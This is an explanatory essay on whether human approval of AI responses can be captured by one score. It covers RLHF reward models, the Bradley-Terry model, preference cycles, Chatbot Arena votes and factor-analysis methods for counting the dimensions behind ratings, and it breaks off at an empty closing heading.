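# Is human approval of AI responses one-dimensional?

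## What does it mean to say that approval has one dimension?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further on human judgments. Usually, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Most training methods use many of these comparisons to give each response a single score, then train the assistant to write responses that score highly. This works as intended only if a single score can represent what people approve of. People may approve of one response because it solves the problem and another because it declines to help with something dangerous, and it is not obvious that these two merits lie on one scale. Psychologists and statisticians have asked since the 1920s whether judgments of things like handwriting, children's drawings and coffee fit on one scale, and most of the methods for answering this question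 come from their work.

### From pairwise judgments to a trained assistant

The standard procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) credits it to Paul Christiano and colleagues. The survey also explains why people are asked to compare responses instead of grading them. Comparisons come naturally, whereas absolute ratings are harder to collect, although they carry more information.

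Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describe the steps in full in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They had crowdworkers chat with a language model that offered two responses at every turn. For one dataset, the workers asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For another, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The first round of collection produced about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers could also mark how strong a preference was, but the researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, whether the preference was modest or strong.

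The next step is to train a reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the scalar reward. Training adjusts the reward model so that the response the worker chose tends to get the higher number. In the last stage, the assistant writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. Bai and colleagues subtracted a small penalty when the assistant drifted from its starting model, but otherwise used the score itself as the reward. They said there was "no good reason" for this beyond precedent and simplicity. The workers' reasons for their choices affect the assistant only through that score.

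Newer methods often skip the separate reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys many of them. The best known, direct preference optimization, trains the assistant directly on the pairs, but it keeps the same formula for how scores produce choices, so it still uses a single scale.

### The Bradley-Terry model

That formula is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of two responses. The chance that a person prefers A is then

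P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. Suppose A has a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance that A wins is 1/1.37, or 73%. Now add a response C with a score of −0.5. B should also beat C 73% of the time, and A, which is 2 points ahead of C, should beat it 88% of the time. The odds of A beating C, 7.4 to 1, are the product of the odds of A beating B and of B beating C, which are each about 2.7 to 1. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) show in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that this multiplication rule is enough to derive the whole model. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction.

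The model therefore restricts which percentages are possible, so statisticians can test it. Four items form six pairs, and without the model each pair could have any percentage. With the model, three numbers determine all six percentages, since one of the four scores can be set to zero. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) applies the model to a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. The observed counts differed from the fitted ones by no more than chance would often produce. In Bradley's experience with food and consumer testing, the model usually fits well.

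The formula can fit well and still mispredict many choices. Where it gives 73%, the best guess is wrong 27% of the time. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness was very well calibrated, meaning that its predicted percentages matched the observed ones. A later model of theirs, trained on all their data, correctly predicted the worker's choice in 67% to 74% of the comparisons held back for testing, depending on the batch.

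Ernst Zermelo first worked out the Bradley-Terry model in the late 1920s, for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton and colleagues present it as one way to get a "uni-dimensional rating". The psychologist Louis Thurstone had arrived at nearly the same model by different reasoning in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He supposed that a judge's inner reaction to a specimen varies from one occasion to the next, and that the judge reports which of two reactions was stronger. If the reactions vary independently along a bell curve of the same width for every specimen, the share of judgments that favor one specimen over another gives the distance between them on a scale. If the difference between the reactions instead follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. The two models usually fit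 real data almost identically.

Thurstone held that the experimenter must first specify the attribute being compared, because the attribute defines the scale, which he called "at best an artificial construct". An instruction to choose the "better" response leaves the rater to decide what attribute to compare.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

The attributes that have mattered most for assistants are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which Amanda Askell and colleagues proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). A helpful assistant clearly tries to do the task or answer the question, without padding, and asks for more information when needed. An honest assistant gives accurate information, including about its own abilities and knowledge, and expresses the right amount of doubt, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence are true about 80% of the time.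 A harmless assistant does not insult or discriminate, refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences. Askell and colleagues accepted that ideas of harm differ between people and cultures.

These aims can conflict. When someone asks for instructions to build a bomb, no response can be both helpful and harmless. An appendix to the paper discusses whether the three aims reduce to one and distinguishes conflicts among one person's aims from conflicts between people. The distinction matters because a single score can handle either kind of conflict well and still have trouble with the other.

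### Four claims in one phrase

"Approval is one-dimensional" can express at least four different claims:

- One score per response reproduces people's choices, in the way the Bradley-Terry formula describes.
- One underlying cause, or latent dimension, produces the ratings of every attribute.
- All raters share one ordering of the responses.
- The same weighting of attributes holds for every prompt.

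A single score does not imply a single cause, because a score can combine several. Suppose every rater judges by the sum 0.75 × helpfulness + 0.25 × harmlessness, and knowing how helpful a response is gives no clue to how harmless it is. Approval then has two causes, but each response has exactly one total. If choices follow the formula with that total as the score, the Bradley-Terry model will fit however many comparisons anyone collects. The same is true with ten attributes instead of two. Statisticians have long used the model in this form. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* entry describes a version by A. Springall in which the logarithm of an item's strength (r in the formula above) is a weighted sum of several measured variables.

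In a real example from Bradley, tasters compared eight coffees that differed in brew strength, roast colour and brand, with 26 judgments on each of the 28 pairs. The analysis gave each coffee one score, then split that score into contributions from the three factors. These contributions did not simply add up, because the effect of one factor depended on another, well beyond what chance would explain. Each coffee still had a single score, even though three factors and their interactions produced it.

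Overall choices alone cannot show how many causes lie behind them, so people have to judge the attributes separately. Bradley describes a 1969 extension in which a judge compares the same pair on several attributes. Each attribute has its own set of scores, and further parameters measure how strongly the answers are correlated across attributes. Factor analysis, psychometricians' usual method for counting latent dimensions, also uses such correlations.

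A model can fit well even when the data are meaningless. Documentation on the Personality Project website gives an example in which Thurstone's method fits random rankings of five items almost perfectly. In random rankings, each item ranks above any other about half the time, which is what the method predicts when all five items have equal scores.

A single cause can also determine all the ratings without producing a shared ordering. Suppose raters respond only to length, but some score longer responses higher on every attribute and others score them lower. The two groups will then rank the responses in opposite orders.

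Nor does a shared ordering guarantee that one score will reproduce the choices. Let everyone lean towards A over B and B over C, with A beating B 73% of the time and B beating C 73% of the time, but let A beat C only 75% of the time, where the formula requires 88%. The order is clear and no set of scores gives all three figures. (Choices that run in a circle, with C beating A, would be a more drastic failure.)

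The weighting may also change with the prompt. Raters may care almost only about helpfulness when the request is for a limerick, and mostly about harmlessness when the question is about drug doses. If they all shift in the same way, they still agree on the order of the responses to each prompt. One score per response can still reproduce their choices, because the two responses in a pair always answer the same prompt and the reward model takes that prompt as input. It can therefore learn different weights for limericks and for drug questions. Only the fixed sum with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 must be dropped. If one cause made all the attributes rise and fall together, nobody could recover the weights from the choices, because any positive weights would put the responses in the same order.

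### Two consistent judges who disagree

Disagreement between raters is the easiest of these failures to miss. For example, someone asks an assistant how to come off a prescribed sedative. Response A gives a complete schedule of doses. Response B gives no doses and refers the person to a doctor. Response C outlines the usual approach and adds a warning. Two judges, Ruth and Omar, agree on how helpful and how harmless each response is. Ruth weights helpfulness at 0.75 and harmlessness at 0.25, and Omar does the reverse.

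| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Ruth's total | Omar's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Each judge is consistent. Each could keep the same weights for every prompt, and each one's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with that judge's own totals. But Ruth prefers A to B 73% of the time, and Omar only 27% of the time. If we pool an equal number of judgments from each, every response wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. A reward model that fit these pooled percentages exactly would give all three responses the same score, even though neither judge thinks they are equally good.

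The split is almost as hard to detect when the mixture is uneven. If four raters share Ruth's preferences for every one who shares Omar's, A beats C 57.3% of the time, and C beats B equally often. From these rates, the formula predicts that A will beat B 64.4% of the time, while the true pooled figure is 63.9%. Detecting that gap of half a percentage point would take tens of thousands of comparisons of these three responses, even though a fifth of the raters rank them in the opposite order.

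Thurstone's law of comparative judgment was primarily about one observer. Thurstone thought it was safe to extend it to a group, provided the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". It is hard to tell from simple agreement rates whether raters of AI responses are split like this. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of pairs, where tossing a coin would give 50%. Agreement could be that low because raters weigh qualities differently, because they are careless, or because the responses in a pair are about equally good. We need models that give each rater separate weights to begin to distinguish these explanations.

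Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper includes a small real example, which Bradley retells, of pooled judgments hiding a disagreement. Two tasters compared roast pork from hogs raised on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The first taster preferred diet 1 in only one of its ten comparisons, and diets 2 and 3 in seven of ten each. The second preferred diet 1 in seven, diet 2 in five and diet 3 in three. Added together, the wins come to 8, 12 and 10 out of 20, and the test for any difference between the diets gives a chi-square of 1.07, which chance alone would exceed more than half the time. Anyone who had kept only these pooled counts would have concluded that the diets made no difference to the taste. But the test for disagreement between the tasters gives 8.50, which chance would exceed only one to two times in a hundred. Thirty judgments are very few, and the test is only approximate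 at that size.

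## Can choices alone show that one score is not enough?

Choices alone can sometimes show that one score is not enough, because a single score per response allows only certain patterns of choice. No set of scores can reproduce the other patterns. But noise and disagreement between people can also produce those patterns.

### What a single score forbids

The mildest rule is weak stochastic transitivity. If people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they must also choose A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity adds that A must beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. The Bradley-Terry model fixes the exact figure, because the odds multiply. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. Each figure means odds of 3 to 1, so A's odds against C must be 9 to 1, or 90%. Xu and Kankanhalli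 (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, derive the general formula. If the first two win rates are p and q, the third must be

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Now suppose A beats C only 60% of the time. That violates the Bradley-Terry rule and strong transitivity, which requires at least 75%, but not weak transitivity. The majorities still put the responses in the order A, B, C, so a single score can predict the more likely winner of every pair, although it gets the percentages wrong.

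However, a model that gets the percentages wrong can also get the ranking wrong. Suppose A beats B 52% of the time and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. A wins both of its matchups. But when every pair has the same number of comparisons, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the responses by total wins, so B comes first because it beats C so often. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a similar example, in which the fitted ranking is wrong even though the majority is right about every pair.

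The multiplication rule is also very sensitive to win rates near 0% or 100%. If A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time, A should beat B 67% of the time. If A beats C 98% of the time instead, the prediction drops to 50%. A test that relies on lopsided pairs therefore needs a lot of votes.

### A judge who goes round in a circle

A cycle breaks all of these rules at once. Take three responses with scores for three attributes:

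| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Suppose a judge compares responses on helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and picks whichever wins on more of the three. Response A beats B on helpfulness and harmlessness, B beats C on helpfulness and honesty, and C beats A on harmlessness and honesty. The judge therefore picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No single score can produce these choices, because A would have to score higher than itself.

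A second judge, who adds the three ratings with equal weight, gives every response a 6 and has no preference. The two judges agree on every rating and differ only in how they combine them. The first judge ignores margins, so A beats B two to one even though it wins two attributes by one point each and loses on honesty by two. A judge who adds ratings never has cyclic preferences, however many attributes go into the sum. So a cycle is evidence about how people combine attributes at least as much as about how many attributes they use.

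### Cycles without an inconsistent voter

The same table can produce a cycle even when everyone is consistent. Suppose three voters each care about only one attribute. The helpfulness voter ranks the responses A, B, C; the harmlessness voter ranks them C, A, B; and the honesty voter ranks them B, C, A. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

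One person's choices can also form a cycle. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student whose advisor chooses between two meeting places three times a week. Over many weeks, the advisor picks the alumni center over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two thirds of the time. Her choices seem irrational until she explains that she always picks whichever place is closer to where she taught that day, and she teaches in a different building on Monday, Wednesday and Friday. In judgments of AI responses, the prompt plays the role of the building. If we pool votes across prompts, models can form a cycle even if every voter ranks the answers to each prompt consistently.

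Pooling can also break the Bradley-Terry rule even when raters don't disagree about the order. Mixing two kinds of rater in equal numbers produces the earlier example, with win rates of 73%, 73% and 75%, where the formula requires 88% for the last. One kind is careful and follows the formula, with A three points above B and B three points above C, so they prefer A to B and B to C 95% of the time each, and A to C almost always. The other kind chooses at random, which also follows the formula, with all scores equal. In general, a mixture of raters who each obey the Bradley-Terry rule does not obey it, so a violation in pooled data may show only that some raters weren't paying attention.

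### Telling a cycle from noise

Even a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly will sometimes cycle by chance. With true win rates of 75%, 75% and 90%, three single choices form a cycle about 11% of the time, compared with 25% for someone who tosses a coin. But the formula implies that the two possible directions of the cycle are equally common. Xing states the same condition in terms of log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), showing that some set of scores fits the win rates exactly if and only if the log-odds around every loop add up to zero.

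The classic attempt to find cycles in individuals' preferences is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky offered people pairs drawn from five gambles, in which bigger prizes came with smaller chances of winning. Each person faced each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other choices in between to make earlier answers hard to remember. Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if the person chose it more than half the time, and concluded that some people's preferences were cyclical. He had selected the eight participants from 18 volunteers, using a screening round to identify people prone to such cycles.

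There are two problems with that conclusion. Iverson and Falmagne pointed out in 1985 that the usual significance test does not suit a hypothesis made of inequalities, and with the correct test only one of Tversky's violations was significant. The other problem is the one the advisor illustrates: a majority cycle is compatible with a consistent ranking at every moment. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a different hypothesis. They supposed that a person always has some complete ranking in mind, but that the ranking may change from one choice to the next. This implies a limit called the triangle inequality:

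P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, then B ranks above A in at most 10% of the person's rankings, and C ranks above B in at most 10%. A must therefore rank above C in at least 80% of them. The table shows how this differs from the other rules.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Bradley-Terry requires | Weak transitivity | Could a mixture of rankings produce it? |
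|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 60% | 90% | holds | yes |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | 99% | holds | no |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | 80% | fails | yes |

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data, six of the eight people had choice rates outside the limits, but only one was outside by more than chance would explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles, giving 54 data sets. Two of these, both from the same student, were significantly outside the limits, and chance alone would produce two or three. The test caught about 77% of the violations generated in simulations, so it was strong enough to find them. *Risky decision making* also lists several studies that tried and failed to replicate Tversky's pattern.

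In the student data, the number of cycles was a poor guide to whether a student's choice rates broke the limits. One student whose rates were all within the limits produced 49 cyclic triples out of a possible 100. The student who did break the limits produced only 29 in one of the two sets.

Failing to find a cycle is also weak evidence, since a small sample can miss one that exists. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) tests the null hypothesis that weak transitivity fails somewhere, so transitivity is established only if the data reject it. By Toyoda's formula, if A is chosen over B, B over C, and A over C in 60% of the sampled comparisons for each pair, establishing transitivity at the 5% level takes about 105 comparisons per pair. At 55%, it takes about 420. The Anthropic data described earlier cannot be used to test transitivity, because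 crowdworkers saw only two responses at each turn and a cycle needs at least three.

### Votes on AI responses

Chatbot Arena, a public website, has far more repeated comparisons. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Pairs of models collect votes from many people on many prompts, so the votes can be used to test whether one score per model is enough, which is a slightly different question from whether one score per response is enough.

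Xing analysed about 15,000 votes on 74 pairs of models, leaving out ties. The method splits the log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a part that circulates around loops. The circulating part made up 4.2% of the total, measured in squared log-odds. If a single score per model were exactly right, sampling noise would produce about 2.5%, and a share of at least 4.2% would occur less than 1% of the time. Xing could therefore reject every possible set of scores. But the best set lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, compared with the one bit in a coin toss, and some of that loss was noise. No individual loop stood out. The evidence against a single score was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

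Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found a more specific failure in a log of 1.8 million votes. When two models are closely related, the stronger one wins more often than their scores imply. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against the same other models implied 60.3%. The log-odds of winning were about 1.37 times what the Bradley-Terry model predicts between versions of one model, 1.26 times between sizes of the same generation, and 1.12 times between other models from the same lab.

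One explanation goes back to Thurstone. The simple version of his law of comparative judgment treats a judge's reactions to two items as independent, but sibling models share many quirks, so someone who likes the style of one will probably like the style of the other. These shared reactions cancel out, and the vote depends on the few things that differ. Lasting differences in taste between voters could produce the same pattern, and Bakshi and colleagues say that Arena data cannot be used to tell the two explanations apart. Either way, the effect stretches the gap between two scores without changing which is higher, so it breaks the multiplication rule without creating any cycles. Correcting for it barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

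Some Arena majorities form a cycle. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three older models, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-Snoozy, each of which beat one of the other two and lost to the other. A search through many sets of three models will find some cycles by chance, especially among closely matched models. In the same data, one model beat every other model head to head, so it is not part of any cycle.

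None of this shows how often one person's choices cycle. The public votes do not include voter identities, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out. Someone would have to repeat Tversky's experiment with AI responses, asking one person many times to compare the same three responses to one prompt, with other comparisons in between.

### A reward model that can represent cycles

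If cycles turn out to matter, a reward model can accommodate them. The general preference model of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, gives each response a list of numbers (a vector) where a standard reward model gives it one. In the simplest version, response i gets two numbers, a_i and b_i, and the log-odds that it beats response j are

a_i × b_j − b_i × a_j

Swapping the two responses reverses the sign, so their win rates add up to 100%. If b equals 1 for every response, the expression becomes a_i − a_j, which is the Bradley-Terry model. But if we place three responses at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next 70% of the time. Longer vectors add more terms of the same kind, and with enough of them the model can reproduce any set of win rates. It still processes each response only once, whereas models that read two responses together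 have to process every pair.

Zhang and colleagues trained this model and a Bradley-Terry reward model on the same roughly 80,000 pairs, then tested both on RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. Built on the small language model Gemma 2B, the general model picked the better response 82.3% of the time and the Bradley-Terry model 74.9%. Built on the larger Llama 3.1 8B, they scored 91.9% and 90.6%. These results can't show whether people's preferences cycle, because one pair per prompt can't form a loop and a single score could in principle get every pair right. The extra numbers may have given the general model its larger lead on Gemma 2B by making the smaller model easier to train.

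Zhang and colleagues also report that their model reached 100% accuracy on cyclic preferences, while the Bradley-Terry model scored between 50% and 63%. A single score can get at most two of the three pairs in a three-way cycle right. They built these cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI ratings on separate attributes. For example, they might count A as better than B for its honesty, B as better than C for its helpfulness, and C as better than A for its honesty. The result shows that their model can learn a cycle if there is one, but no person made the choices in these cycles.

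A better test is whether the extra flexibility helps predict real votes. On the Arena data, Bakshi and colleagues found that models of this kind were almost no better than Bradley-Terry at predicting votes they had not been fitted to. *Inclusion Arena* (2025) describes a platform that collects votes inside everyday apps and fits two numbers to each language model, much as above. The second number is close to 1, as in the Bradley-Terry case, for models on that platform, but more spread out for those on Chatbot Arena. This suggests that cycles are less common in everyday use, where the extra flexibility may therefore help even less, although a plot of fitted values is not a significance test.

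### Cycles in AI judges

Developers often use a language model in place of a human rater, and studies have counted how often these judges cycle. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how close the responses were, since a perfect Bradley-Terry judge would cycle 11% of the time in the example above. Some models also favour whichever option appears in a particular position, which can create cycles that have nothing to do with the responses' content. Across 20 models, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) finds that the more capable ones cycle less (a correlation of −0.67), though the trend weakens somewhat when the models with the strongest position bias are excluded.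 None of these figures should be taken as an estimate for people.

### Voting rules for cycles

When pooled votes cycle, "train the assistant to give the best response" no longer has a clear meaning, because every response loses to another. Voting theorists address this with a maximal lottery, which assigns each option a probability so that a random draw wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival. For the three voters above, the lottery gives A, B and C a third each. If one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it.

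*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes training assistants towards the maximal lottery because standard training can violate majority rule, as in the example where B scored higher than A. Nash learning, one of the methods that Raheja and Pochhi survey, looks for an assistant that no other assistant beats on average. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that Nash learning gives the maximal lottery when there is a single prompt with a fixed set of responses and no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

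Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, computed the lottery for a set of models from votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). It put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so there was no cycle at the top, which would have spread the weight over several models. They then divided the votes into four groups by prompt language and looked for the lottery with the highest win rate in the group where it did worst. That lottery spread its weight over four models, so the language groups differed in their preferences even though the pooled votes had a clear winner.

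A real cycle shows that no single score can explain the choices that produced it, although if those choices are pooled votes, each person's own choices may still fit a single score. The absence of cycles does not show that approval has a single cause, because a judge who adds up several attributes also produces no cycles.

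## How do psychometricians count the dimensions behind ratings?

If people nearly always rate the same responses as helpful, harmless and honest, a single latent dimension may explain all three ratings. Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, have several methods for deciding how many dimensions underlie a set of ratings. These methods can give different answers, and one of the most popular is among the least reliable.

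### From ratings to eigenvalues

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each response and a column for each attribute. The correlations between the columns form a square matrix, with 1s on the diagonal because every rating correlates perfectly with itself. Factor analysis explains the other correlations by splitting each rating into two parts. One part is a factor (another name for a latent dimension) multiplied by a number called a loading. The other part belongs to that rating alone and includes random error. With a single factor, the correlation between two ratings is the product of their loadings, so ratings with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56.

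To see how much variation one dimension could account for, we rescale each rating to have a variance of 1, then find the weighted sum of the ratings that varies most. The squared weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give more variance. The variance of this sum is the first eigenvalue of the ratings' correlation matrix. The second eigenvalue is the largest variance of any such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. There are as many eigenvalues as ratings, and they add up to the number of ratings.

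If people rate five attributes and every pair of attributes correlates at r, the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is 1 + 4r and the other four are 1 − r each. When r is about 0.56, the first eigenvalue is 3.25, which is 65% of the total of 5. The remaining 35% is variance specific to each rating, not evidence of other dimensions, because one factor with loadings of 0.75 explains every correlation in the matrix.

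### Counting the eigenvalues above 1

The simplest way to choose the number of factors is to count the eigenvalues above 1, a rule the psychologist Henry Kaiser popularised in 1960. The idea is that a real dimension should account for more variance than a single rating does. Simulations have repeatedly shown that the rule works badly, and Braeken and van Assen (2017), in *An empirical Kaiser criterion*, attribute its continuing popularity mostly to its simplicity and to software that uses it by default. McArdle (2016) quotes the psychologist Bill Revelle, who called it the "worst rule" for choosing the number of factors, though he said there is no best one.

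The rule can miss a factor even with unlimited data. Take four ratings that form two pairs:

| | Useful | Complete | Safe | Respectful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Complete | 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Safe | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Respectful | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |

The eigenvalues are 2.5, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. Only one is above 1, so the rule gives one factor. But two factors, one for each pair, can produce the same matrix if they correlate at 0.57 and each rating has a loading of 0.84 on its pair's factor. Two ratings in the same pair then correlate at 0.84 × 0.84, or 0.7, and two ratings from different pairs at 0.7 × 0.57, or 0.4.

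The second eigenvalue is small because it measures how much the two pairs differ, and they differ little when their factors are closely correlated. Braeken and van Assen give a formula for the case where all loadings are equal. With J ratings per factor, the eigenvalues of the later factors exceed 1 only if the correlation between factors is below (J − 1)/J. The limit is 0.5 with two ratings per factor, 0.67 with three and 0.875 with eight. A researcher who suspects that two dimensions are closely related therefore needs several ratings of each.

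A large first eigenvalue doesn't rule out a second factor either. If we replace all six correlations in the table with their average, 0.5, a single factor explains the new matrix perfectly. Both matrices have a first eigenvalue of 2.5, or 62.5% of the total. Only the remaining eigenvalues differ, at 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 for the original matrix and 0.5 each for the new one.

Raymond Cattell's 1966 scree plot takes these later eigenvalues into account. Researchers plot all the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and keep the factors before the bend where the line levels off. Finding the bend takes some judgment. In the two-pair example, one person might see the line flatten after the second eigenvalue and keep two factors, while another might focus on the drop from 2.5 to 0.9 and keep one.

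### Comparing the eigenvalues with random data

In a sample, the eigenvalue rule more often gives too many factors. Even if the ratings are unrelated, some will correlate by chance, and about half of the eigenvalues will be above 1. With ten unrelated ratings of 300 responses, the largest can reach about 1.4.

*A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis* (Horn, 1965) proposed subtracting the part of each eigenvalue that sampling error could produce. In the modern version, called parallel analysis, a researcher generates many tables of random numbers the same size as the real one and computes the eigenvalues of each. The researcher compares the first real eigenvalue with the first random ones, the second with the second random ones, and so on, counting factors until a real eigenvalue fails to exceed the random ones. Horn tried the method on 65 ability measures from 297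 people, according to McArdle's commentary in *Psychometrika* (2016). The eigenvalue rule gave 16 factors and parallel analysis gave nine.

*Development of the awareness, skills, knowledge* reports a typical case, a questionnaire about cultural competence with 84 items and 204 respondents. These are the first seven eigenvalues:

| Position | Real data | Random data, average | Random data, 95th percentile |
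|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.51 | 2.58 | 2.70 |
| 2 | 5.34 | 2.45 | 2.54 |
| 3 | 4.02 | 2.36 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 2.91 | 2.28 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 2.22 | 2.21 | 2.27 |
| 6 | 2.15 | 2.14 | 2.20 |
| 7 | 1.88 | 2.08 | 2.14 |

At least ten of the real eigenvalues are above 1. The researchers compared them with the 95th percentile and kept four factors. If they had used the average, which is also common, they would have kept six, although the fifth and sixth eigenvalues exceed the average by only about 0.01 and 0.003.

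*Risky Business*, a paper on factor analysis of survey data, reports that comparison studies have consistently found parallel analysis more accurate than the eigenvalue rule or the scree plot. But parallel analysis tends to give too few factors when the true ones are closely correlated, which is a serious problem if we want to know whether approval has one dimension or several related ones. Random tables have no factors, so they are a fair comparison for the first eigenvalue. They are too strict a comparison for the second, because the eigenvalues have a fixed sum and a large first one leaves less for the rest. In the two-pair example, the first eigenvalue is 2.5 out of a total of 4. The second can't get above 0.9, while the random ones approach 1 as the sample grows, so parallel analysis would give one factor however many responses people rated.

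Braeken and van Assen found the same problem in simulations. When they simulated 250 respondents and five factors that correlated at 0.8, with 16 ratings of each factor, parallel analysis never gave the right number of factors, even though the ratings were highly reliable.

A better comparison for the second eigenvalue is random data that already contain one factor. *Comparing the Effects of Different Smoothing Algorithms on the Assessment of Dimensionality* describes such a method, proposed by Green and colleagues. The researcher fits a one-factor model, simulates data from it, and checks whether the real second eigenvalue is larger than the simulated ones. In the two-pair example, one-factor data would have a second eigenvalue of about 0.5, plus some sampling error, so the real value of 0.9 would be clearly larger in a sample of a few hundred. Braeken and van Assen's criterion similarly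 lowers its threshold after each factor, but never below 1, so it would miss this second factor too.

### Testing a one-factor model

Once researchers have chosen a number of factors, exploratory factor analysis estimates each rating's loading on each factor. Many sets of loadings fit equally well, because rotating the factors leaves the predicted correlations unchanged. Researchers usually choose a rotation that gives each rating a high loading on one factor and low loadings on the others, which makes the factors easier to name.

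In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers decide in advance which ratings depend on which factors and then test how well the model reproduces the correlations. To test whether ratings have one dimension, they fit a model with one factor.

This test needs at least four ratings. With three, a one-factor model has three loadings to fit three correlations, so it can usually match them exactly, whatever produced them. If a dataset has only one rating each for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, a perfect one-factor fit is no evidence that the three ratings share a single dimension.

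Four ratings have six correlations, which is enough to detect a model that fits badly. In the two-pair example, the best single factor (by least squares) gives every rating a loading of 0.71 and predicts a correlation of 0.5 between any two ratings. The actual correlations are 0.7 within pairs and 0.4 across pairs. If one factor were enough, the ratings would be uncorrelated among responses with the same value on that factor, a property called local independence. Here, once we hold the factor constant, "useful" and "complete" still correlate at 0.4, as do "safe" and "respectful", while ratings from different pairs correlate at −0.2. These remaining correlations also show which ratings the missing factor connects.

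Fit indices summarise such discrepancies in one number. Reise, Scheines and colleagues (2013), in *Multidimensionality and Structural Coefficient Bias in Structural Equation Modeling*, use three common ones:

- The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is the typical gap between the real and predicted correlations. The usual cut-off is 0.08. The one-factor model of the two pairs has a value of 0.11, so it fails.
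- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to how many ways the model had to be wrong. It should be below 0.06.
- The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which all the ratings are unrelated. It should be above 0.95.

Sometimes a statistical model produces an impossible estimate. For example, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports a correlation above 1 between two factors in its analysis of ratings of AI models. A correlation above 1 often means that the data can't distinguish the two factors.

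### When is one total good enough?

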